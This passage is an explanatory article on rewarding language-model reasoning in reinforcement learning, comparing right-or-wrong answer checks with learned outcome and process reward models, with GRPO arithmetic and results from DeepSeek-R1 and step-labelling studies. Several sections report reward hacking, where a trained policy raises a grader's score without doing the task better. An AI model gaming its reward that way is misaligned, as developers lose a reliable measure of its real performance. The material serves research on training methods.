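# Binary outcome rewards versus learned and process rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning

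## How a model is rewarded for reasoning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a language model on problems whose solutions can be scored. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

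Researchers disagree about what the grader should evaluate. The simplest grader compares the final answer with a known one and returns 1 or 0. Other graders are neural networks, some of which evaluate the reasoning line by line.

### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and the software draws one token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions, so the language model being trained is a policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats the problem plus whatever the model has written so far as the situation, and the next token as the action.

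Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, much of it from the web. It absorbs many facts this way but is bad at answering questions. Lambert's example is Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about the American president in 2006, it names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

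The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example solutions and train the model to imitate them. If the examples include intermediate reasoning, the model also learns to write such reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The weakness of imitation is that the model learns to reproduce whatever kind of reasoning the examples contain.

Reinforcement learning needs problems but no worked solutions. Lambert describes a cycle of sampling many answers to many questions, taking a gradient step toward the correct ones, and repeating this on the same questions. A gradient step is a small change to the model's parameters that makes a given piece of text more or less probable. SFT normally goes over its data once or twice, while this kind of training may revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. Only the model's own attempts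 receive a score, so a way of solving a problem has to appear among the samples before training can make it more probable.

### When the reward comes, and what produces it

Discussions of rewards often conflate two independent choices. The first is whether to reward only the final answer (an outcome reward) or the intermediate steps (a process reward). The second is whether the grader is a fixed program or a learned reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict how good a response or a step is. All four combinations of these choices exist.

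| | A fixed rule gives the score | A trained model gives the score |
|---|---|---|
| **One score, for the final answer** | Answer matching: a program compares the answer with a reference | Outcome reward model: a network estimates the chance that the answer is right |
| **A score for each step** | Proof checking: a proof assistant accepts or rejects each line | Process reward model: a network judges each step of ordinary written reasoning |

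*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case of answer matching. For a maths problem, the model must put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program can find and check it. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the submitted code against a set of test cases. A program that decides in this way whether an answer is right is called a checker, and training on its results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, a member of the group that coined the term, says that they first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They chose "verifiable" because many programs can solve the same coding task, so a test suite can verify an answer even when there is no single true answer.

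As a formula, the binary outcome reward for an answer *y* to a problem *x* is

R(x, y) = 1 if â(y) = a, and R(x, y) = 0 otherwise,

where â(y) is the final answer that the checker extracts from the text and *a* is the reference answer. (For code, read the condition as "the program passes the tests".) The formula contains no term for the length of the solution, its method or its soundness. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake in its third line and a cancelling mistake in its fifth gets a 1. A model that reasons well for two pages and slips in the last addition gets a 0. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share that contain a wrong step is the trace error, and nothing in the formula pushes it down directly.

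Graders can make mistakes. A false negative is a right answer that the grader marks as wrong, for example because the model wrote 0.5 where the reference has 1/2. A false positive is a wrong answer or step that the grader marks as right. The reward in a real training run is also not always purely binary. Guo and colleagues add a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in the designated tags, and they weight it equally with the accuracy reward.

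An outcome reward model (ORM) replaces the checker with an estimate of whether a solution's final answer is right. Pan and colleagues trace the idea to 2021 work by Cobbe and others, which also introduced GSM8K, a widely used set of maths word problems. Developers label each solution in a collection by whether its final answer was right, then train a network to predict the label. Lambert points out that an ORM usually produces a probability at every token, which makes it look as if it judges individual steps. But in training, every token of a right solution is labelled 1 and every token of a wrong solution is labelled 0, so the labels contain no information about where a solution went wrong.

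ORMs also differ from the reward models used to train chat assistants, which learn from people's comparisons of two responses to predict which one people would prefer. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book (Verma, 2026), describes preference training as teaching a model taste, with a learned judge scoring its responses, and RLVR as teaching it judgement, with a program scoring them.

A rule can also grade individual steps, provided the reasoning is in a formal language. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) use Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs by computer. A Lean proof is largely a sequence of commands called tactics, each of which reduces what remains for the model to prove. Lean reports an error at any tactic that fails. A tactic without an error is a sound step, even if the proof is never completed. Kim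 and Yun turn these reports into rewards. Every tactic in a completed proof gets 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one fixed value, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another, on the grounds that whatever follows an invalid step depends on it. This method needs no trained grader, but the model must write in Lean.

Most reasoning is written in ordinary prose, where no program can certify a step. A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores the steps instead. In the common design that Lambert describes, it outputs a score at the end of each step: 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect. Training it therefore requires step labels, which may come from human annotators, stronger models or sampled continuations. The reasoning also has to be divided into steps, usually at line breaks or markers such as "Step 1". Pan and colleagues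 warn that fixed boundaries like these may leave out critical cues for judging the reasoning.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A reward is only a number, and a training algorithm has to convert it into changes in the model. The method that recurs throughout this subject is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in an answer. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. One round goes like this:

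1. The current policy writes a group of G answers to one problem.
2. The grader gives each answer *i* a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the G rewards, and from them each answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.
4. Every token in answer *i* receives the advantage Aᵢ.
5. A gradient step makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A limit known as clipping removes the incentive to move probabilities too far from those of the policy that wrote the answers.

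The advantage is a measure of how much better an answer scored than expected, and here "expected" just means the group's average.

Take a group of 16, the size that Guo and colleagues used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model they trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT beforehand. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. For binary rewards with k right answers out of G, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the standard deviation as √(k(G − k)) / G, which comes to √48 / 16 = 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two sides balance, since four times 1.73 equals twelve times 0.58 up to rounding. (Software that divides by 15 instead of 16 inside the standard deviation gets 0.447 and slightly smaller advantages.)

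The same arithmetic gives quite different numbers when the problem is harder or easier for the model:

| Right answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

When only one answer in a group is right, that answer gets a very large push, but the update from the whole group is not necessarily at its largest. Bay and Yearick prove that with binary rewards, a group's update equals σ, the standard deviation of its rewards, multiplied by the difference between the average direction that would make the right answers more probable and the average direction that would make the wrong ones more probable. σ is 0.242 when one answer in 16 is right and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even split,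 so it is largest for problems the model solves about half the time.

In step 4, an outcome reward gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If one of the four right answers is 400 tokens long and includes a false start that the model later abandons, all 400 tokens get +1.73. If a wrong answer begins with ten flawless steps, those steps still get −0.58. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. GRPO with an outcome reward relies on averaging over many samples for this. A good step should appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so its probability should rise. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for process rewards, which standardises the step scores across the whole group. A token's advantage is then the sum of the standardised scores for all steps that end at or after that token, so two tokens in the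 same answer can have different advantages.

Many runs also subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model at or near the start of training. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models now omit the penalty because their training runs are longer, their rewards are less prone to over-optimisation, and the model can explore more freely without it.

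### When every answer gets the same score

If all 16 answers are right, the mean is 1 and every reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The same thing happens if all 16 are wrong, with a mean of 0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in both cases. *ExTra* (2026) explains that the part of the update that comes from the reward is then exactly zero, and only the KL penalty remains, if the run has one. Sixteen wrong attempts may differ a great deal in quality, but they all receive a reward of 0, so the model can't learn from those differences through the answer reward.

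Unanimous groups, in which the samples are all right or all wrong, are common. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on any one try, a group of G samples is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, 16 samples all fail in about 44% of groups, and at a 1% success rate they all fail in about 85%. The standard measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, so the 5% problem has a pass@16 of about 56%.

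Developers deal with the waste mostly by choosing which problems to train on. Lambert writes that many keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. During training, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, throws out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. An ORM or a PRM would also avoid most ties, since it will hardly ever give 16 wrong answers identical scores. But the differences between those scores may not mean anything, and GRPO can magnify them. Because it divides by the standard deviation, a group in which four answers score 0.51 and twelve score 0.50 produces the same advantages as a group with four right answers and twelve wrong ones.

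### The dispute

Some researchers hold that checking the final answer is the best reward available for reasoning. Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found them open to reward hacking in large training runs, meaning that the policy raises the measured reward without doing the task better. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the training. They skipped SFT for a different reason, suspecting that human-defined patterns of reasoning limit what a model will explore. Supporters of the final-answer check extend that suspicion to trained graders, arguing that both example solutions and trained graders introduce an implicit bias toward some ways of reasoning, which a right-or-wrong check avoids. Critics reply that a single mark at the end is too little to learn from, and *DeepSeekMath* had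 already cautioned that it may be neither sufficient nor efficient for complex mathematics. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse but reliable if the checker is trustworthy, and PRMs as a denser signal that may be biased or badly calibrated. A binary reward may also be less neutral in practice than its formula suggests, since the base model already has tendencies before training begins, and the training algorithm may favour some answers for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

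## The case for rewarding only the final answer

The DeepSeek-R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, makes the fullest case for answer-only rewards. In it, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek object to the usual practice of teaching models to reason from solutions that people have written or annotated. They argue that such solutions are slow to collect, introduce "cognitive biases", and cap performance, because a model that copies them cannot explore "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". They instead asked the model only for a set format, rewarded it when the final answer was right, and put no constraint on the reasoning in between.

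In the paper's supplement, Guo and colleagues say that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification, where a solver stops to check the last step. A textbook solution shows the approach that worked and omits those that failed, so a model that imitates textbooks gets little practice at noticing when an approach is failing. Guo and colleagues think a capable base model can learn to reflect and verify without examples, given hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

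A right-or-wrong reward suits this aim because it does not depend on the method. Training will still favour methods that reach the right answer more often, which is what the developer wants.

Even a very accurate learned grader may give correct answers different rewards. Suppose that all 16 answers to a problem are right, 12 by a familiar method and 4 by an unfamiliar one, and that the grader gives the familiar solutions 0.97 and the unfamiliar ones 0.93. A binary reward would give all 16 the same score, so each would have an advantage of zero. The learned scores have a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.017, so each unfamiliar solution gets an advantage of −1.73. A gap of 0.04 in the scores therefore makes the model less likely to use a method that works. The numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen with any grader whose scores vary with the method.

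### Three claims inside the argument

As people usually repeat it, the argument runs together three claims about different parts of training.

| Claim | What it counts against | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Example solutions push the model toward human habits | SFT before reinforcement learning | Every kind of reward |
| Trained graders have flaws that training exploits | Learned reward models, whether they score answers or steps | Scores from a fixed rule, including a proof assistant's verdict on each step |
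| Dividing reasoning into steps imposes someone's idea of a step | Process rewards | Outcome rewards, including learned ones |

The claim about examples, which includes the "cognitive biases" and the cap on performance, isn't about rewards. A developer could accept it, skip SFT, and still train the base model with a process reward model, while another could reject it, fine-tune on thousands of worked solutions, and then use a plain answer check. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for example, repeats that reinforcement learning lets a model discover its own strategies while SFT "fundamentally forecloses such exploration", but its proposed method for training search agents works at the level of individual steps.

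Guo and colleagues' claim about trained graders does concern rewards, but it is about reward hacking, which depends on a grader that overrates something bad. The grader in the invented example above instead underrates something good because it looks unusual. A grader could have either fault without the other. The claim about hidden preferences for how to reason depends on the second fault, and Guo and colleagues don't report measuring it.

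Guo and colleagues don't object to every neural grader. In the supplement, they report that a language model comparing an answer with a known reference answer also resists reward hacking well, at least when the answer is a phrase or a sentence. Their objection therefore depends more on whether a grader has a right answer to compare against than on whether it is a program or a neural network.

Guo and colleagues say only that a step is hard to define in general reasoning, which is a practical difficulty. A stronger objection is that any division into steps is biased towards tidy reasoning and against reasoning that doubles back or returns to an abandoned idea. This is plausible, since a grader that marks each line separately has no obvious way to credit a false start that later proves useful. But it goes beyond what Guo and colleagues wrote, and they did not test it.

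### Precedents in board games

The hope that a machine will do better without human examples comes largely from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go professional in 2016, began by imitating human games. AlphaZero, which David Silver and others at DeepMind introduced in 2017, was given only the rules. It started by playing randomly against itself and learned from one number per game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. It later beat the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi and Go.

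In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later holds back progress. In the long run, he wrote, the methods that work best are search and learning, which are general and improve as computing power grows. Silver and Sutton extended this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that a system rewarded by human judgement cannot discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate, and that rewards should come from measurable consequences in the world.

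These precedents favour a reward tied to real results, which gives some reason to score reasoning like a chess game, by its final result, but they don't rule out learned graders. AlphaZero itself depended on a neural network that estimated, at every position, who would win. Silver and Sutton allow a neural network to combine signals from the environment into a reward. And a step grader that learned from millions of final results, with no human labels, would hardly conflict with *The Bitter Lesson*.

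The analogy is also loose because AlphaZero's network started with random parameters, while R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a good deal of worked reasoning. Skipping SFT removes one source of human habits, but the model still has those it learned in pretraining, which is a much larger source.

Guo and colleagues tried to follow AlphaZero more closely by using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a solution piece by piece and uses a learned value model to decide which partial solutions to extend. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, so they limited how many the search could try, but it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. A sufficiently precise value model also proved hard to train. They conclude that such a search can help a finished model answer questions, but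 that using it to improve the model repeatedly remains a significant challenge. R1-Zero therefore uses AlphaZero's scoring by final result without its search or learned evaluation of positions.

### The R1-Zero experiment

The instructions to R1-Zero are a short paragraph describing a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out further instructions to avoid "content-specific biases" and see how the model would develop by itself. The reward weighted format and accuracy equally, so the model could gain as much from using the tags as from answering correctly, though using the tags is far easier to learn.

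The supplement by Guo and colleagues lists training questions from four areas: about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. The reward may not depend on how the model reaches an answer, but the case for it is limited because it only works for questions whose answers a program can check, which excludes much of mathematics.

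Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers, for a total of about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. Guo and colleagues capped each answer at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 from then on, and both accuracy and answer length jumped when the cap rose. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. They put the cost at $202,000, excluding the training of the base model.

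The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the most common of several answers to each question was counted. The average human competitor scored about 38%. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from roughly 55% to 90%.

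The model's writing changed as well. Guo and colleagues counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared now and then between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000, around the time the cap on length doubled. No example solution had shown the model how to do this during the run, and nothing in the reward mentioned it. For supporters, this is the most attractive part of the result: a reward that knew nothing about checking one's work produced a model that appeared to check its work. (How much of the habit was already in the base model is a separate question.)

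Training with a plain answer check, without SFT beforehand, can greatly improve a strong base model's reasoning. This was far from obvious before the paper. The experiment doesn't show whether the check worked better than a learned grader would have, or whether training on examples first would have limited the model.

### What happened when they added examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so Guo and colleagues built the public model, R1, in stages. They call the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Dev1 is the base model after supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. For Dev3, they went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them sampled from Dev2. R1 is Dev3 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

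| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese high-school olympiad (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
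| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The mathematics rows at first appear to strongly support the claim about examples. After a small amount of SFT, the AIME score drops from 77.9% to 59.0% and the CNMO score from 88.1% to 58.0%. The final model scores slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME but still trails it on CNMO and GPQA Diamond, and Guo and colleagues mark both gaps as statistically significant.

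Dev1 scored lower than R1-Zero, but it is a separate model that Guo and colleagues trained from the same base. That base model scored 15.6% on AIME, and training on a few thousand examples, without reinforcement learning, raised the score to 59.0%. This is about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero made in 10,400 steps, so one could equally cite the row as evidence for imitation.

The strategies in these examples were also largely R1-Zero's own, and humans contributed mostly to the presentation. Guo and colleagues sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were readable and had right answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues chose this style because users tend to like reasoning written in the first person. They attribute Dev1's lower scores to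 the limited size of the dataset, not to human habits.

Comparing R1-Zero with Dev2 is fairer, since both went through reinforcement learning and only Dev2 was trained on examples first. In mathematics and science, R1-Zero scores higher on AIME (77.9% to 74.0%), CNMO (88.1% to 73.9%) and GPQA Diamond (75.8% to 70.7%), and ties on MATH-500. Dev2 is well ahead in programming, and it solves 30% of the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 17% for R1-Zero. Human-style examples apparently didn't narrow the search for good strategies in programming, even if they did elsewhere.

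Even in this comparison, the models differed in more than the examples. Dev2's answers were limited to 32,768 tokens throughout its run, whereas R1-Zero's limit doubled during training. Dev2 also received a reward for keeping to one language, which Guo and colleagues found slightly lowered programming scores in a separate test on a smaller model. The 14-point gap on CNMO is large enough to take seriously, but it's impossible to tell how much of it comes from the examples.

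Guo and colleagues report another experiment that bears on the supposed cap. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and another by SFT alone on the 800,000 examples. The first scored 47.0% on AIME and the second 72.6%, and the second also scored higher on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. For a model of this size, imitating good reasoning worked better than discovering it through reinforcement learning. Supporters can answer that most of those examples came from a larger model that had itself learned by trial and error, so some model still has to discover the reasoning first. Guo and colleagues similarly say that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim about examples much narrower, because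 the limit on the student is the quality of the teacher's solutions, and the teacher need not be human.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

The supplement has a short section on failed attempts, in which Guo and colleagues give three reasons for abandoning process reward models:

1. It is hard to say explicitly what counts as a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people cannot label steps on the scale that training requires.
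3. A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which adds the cost of retraining the grader.

They also concede that a process reward model is good at ranking finished answers, or at guiding a search while the language model answers a question. In their experiments, though, these advantages were small compared with the extra computation the reward model added to large-scale reinforcement learning. They add that their failures do not show that such methods cannot produce good reasoning models.

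The concession matters because a grader that can pick the best of a set of answers must carry some real information about quality. If it were strongly biased against valid but unfamiliar reasoning, we would expect its rankings to suffer too. Guo and colleagues describe a grader that works when a developer uses it once, after the answers are written, but becomes unreliable or takes more resources than it is worth when a policy is trained for thousands of steps to raise its scores. This fits the claim about exploitable flaws but gives no particular support to the idea that process rewards impose a style of thought.

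The report is also hard to evaluate, because Guo and colleagues publish no scores for a model trained with process rewards and do not say how they trained the grader or divided solutions into steps. The only reward-hacking curve in the supplement comes from a reward model that graded helpfulness, not reasoning. They support the word "inevitably" with a citation to earlier work. An experienced team's account of its failed attempts is still useful, especially as companies seldom publish their failures. But it does not show whether process rewards failed narrowly or badly, or whether a better grader would have changed the outcome.

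### The missing comparison

Showing that the answer check was responsible for R1-Zero's success would call for a second run with the same base model, questions and number of steps, but with a learned reward in place of the check. Guo and colleagues report no such run, though they do report controlled comparisons on other matters, including GRPO against PPO and training with and without the language reward. They support their choice of grader with one very good result and an explanation of why they did not pursue the alternatives.

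Without the second run, other explanations of the result remain possible. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, suggests one in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so the method needs a base model that already guesses fairly well, and DeepSeek had one. The supplement supports this explanation. Guo and colleagues first tried the approach on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. Both models received the same kind of reward as R1-Zero, so the size and quality of the base model must account for a good part of R1-Zero's success.

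DeepSeek had earlier run something close to the missing comparison, and the learned reward did better. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), released about seven months before R1, describes training a programming model with GRPO. The compiler already provided a pass-or-fail signal, but some problems had only a few tests, so a wrong program could pass. The developers therefore trained a reward model on the compiler's results and used its scores instead. The paper reports that the learned reward "clearly outperforms" the raw signal on two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, and the developers used it in all the paper's later experiments.

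This doesn't refute the case for the answer check, because the problem in 2024 was a weak checker. When Guo and colleagues later assembled contest problems for R1, they generated new tests, threw out any that correct submissions failed, and kept those that caught incorrect ones. With better tests, a learned reward may have less to add. Still, the earlier result counts against the view that a right-or-wrong signal is better in principle, because the learned reward model was trained only on the compiler's verdicts, yet using it as the reward worked better than using the verdicts themselves.

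More recent evidence from programming is mixed. *CodeScaler* (2026) compares learned rewards with binary rewards from running code against tests, using GRPO throughout. Its own reward model matched or beat the binary reward on every training set. On two synthetic sets, KodCode and rStarCoder, it was ahead by 1.72 and 0.64 points with an 8-billion-parameter model, and by 1.71 and 2.18 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. On a third set, DeepCoder, the comparison also included two existing reward models, one general and one made for code, and neither beat the binary reward. *CodeScaler* attributes its reward model's success to training data from problems with verified solutions and to safeguards that kept the training stable.

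Two of the three learned graders did no better than a program that returns 1 or 0, and the third beat it by about two points at most. For a developer without the time or skill to build an unusually good grader, this is a decent argument for the answer check, because it is reliable and easier to build. The results don't suggest that the binary reward won where it did because it left the model free to reason in its own way.

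DeepSeek has also moved toward learned rewards. In November 2025, two months after the *Nature* paper, it released *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which covers the proofs that R1-Zero's training had left out. The paper describes a language model trained to find faults in written proofs, which then supplies the reward for a second model that writes them. A further round of checking catches cases where the first model reports faults that aren't there. The stated aim is to get past "the limitations of final-answer-based rewards".

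DeepSeek's latest models combine the two approaches. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains a separate specialist model for each domain, using fine-tuning and then GRPO. It therefore no longer starts without examples. It still uses rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model being trained also grades responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains both its grading and its answers.

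## The case for rewarding each step

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, with no way to recover from a mistake. On average, one attempt in 1,024 then succeeds. If the developer samples attempts in groups of 16, every attempt fails in about 98% of groups, and the model learns nothing from the answer reward in those groups. It takes about 64 groups, on average, to produce one right answer.

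A group with one right answer also gives a noisy signal. The right answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26, but about seven of the 15 wrong attempts began with a right first step, so the update penalizes that step seven times. The step is still reinforced overall, since +3.87 outweighs seven times −0.26. The problem is that such groups are rare.

Now suppose a grader marks every step up to the first mistake. In a typical group, eight attempts get the first step right and eight get it wrong, so the model can start learning that step immediately. About four attempts also get the second step right, two the third and one the fourth. The grades therefore provide useful information about several steps, even though no attempt comes near the answer. As the early steps become more reliable, more attempts reach the later ones.

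This is the credit assignment argument for process rewards, and it applies beyond language models. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, describe the same difficulty for robots, which often get a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for everything else. They train a classifier to distinguish the actions in past successes from those in past failures, then add its score to the original reward. One robot model learned roughly twice as fast this way. But the classifier needs some successes to learn from, and the ten-step problem has hardly any.

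That problem is also an unusually bad case for outcome rewards. Developers tend to filter out problems this hard and keep ones the model solves fairly often. If a model solves a ten-step problem half the time, it must get each step right about 93% of the time, and nearly every group of 16 answers will contain both right and wrong ones. Step rewards should therefore help most on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

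### Labels from people

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people for them. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark counted as right, and the marked step and all later ones counted as wrong.

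The DeepMind study was the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and maths word problems from GSM8K. In the study, "process-based" training includes imitation of worked solutions, which show the model every step, as well as process rewards. For answer-only training, the researchers prompted the base model with five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned the model on the solutions with right answers, and repeated the cycle.

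| Training | How they picked one of 96 solutions | Wrong final answers (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, then answer-only | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Answer-only | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| ORM as the reward | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then ORM as the reward | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then PRM as the reward | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

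Answer-only training produced almost as many right answers as imitation and needed far less labelling, with one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds. But 19.8% of its right answers came from reasoning with at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% after imitation. In one example, the model correctly works out that a man uses six face masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two, which happens to give the right total for two days.

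The trace errors are rough estimates from 200 solutions per model, and the raters often disagreed. If both raters had to see a mistake, trace error is 7.9% for answer-only training and 4.8% for imitation. If one rater was enough, the figures are 31.7% and 18.0%. It's also unclear how much of the gap comes from the reward. When Uesato and colleagues applied answer-only training to a model that had already imitated worked solutions, trace error was 12.1%, which was not a significant change. The model with 19.8% trace error had seen only the five worked examples in its prompt, and the lack of examples may explain that figure as well as the reward does.

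Replacing the answer check with an ORM as the reward cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the ORM had been trained only on whether final answers were right. Its scores agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the answer labels it had trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad reasoning is more likely to lead to a good result.

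The study's PRM, trained on 1,560 annotated solutions, had about the same trace error as the ORM (3.8% against 3.4%). The study is therefore better evidence for learned graders than for step labels.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) made a much stronger case for step labels. The OpenAI team used models built on GPT-4, tested them on the harder MATH problems, and collected far more human feedback. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid paying people to find obvious mistakes, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had wrong answers.

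The finished PRM scored each solution by multiplying the scores for its steps, which gave the estimated probability that every step was correct. When it chose among many sampled solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, its choice was right 78.2% of the time. On recent calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths exams, which were too new to be in the training data, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

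The ORM and the PRM had learned from very different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large PRM in place of human annotators to label the same solutions both step by step and as a whole, and made a third set of labels by checking only the final answer. Step labels produced the best grader at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also beat the answer check, because the answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Part of the PRM's lead over an ordinary ORM therefore comes from more accurate labels, and the rest from labels that show where the mistake is.

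Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to rank finished solutions, and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. The paper is good evidence that training on step labels makes a reward model better at judging existing solutions, a strength of PRMs that Guo and colleagues later conceded. It doesn't show whether training a model on that reward would improve its reasoning, since a PRM's errors matter much more once a policy can learn to exploit them.

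### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive and can be wrong. Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that annotators for PRM800K qualified by agreeing with reference labels just over 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step and had a language model, the completer, finish it N times. A step is good, on their definition, if it can lead to the right answer. They proposed two labels for step *i*:

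- Hard label: yᵢ = 1 if at least one of the N continuations reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.
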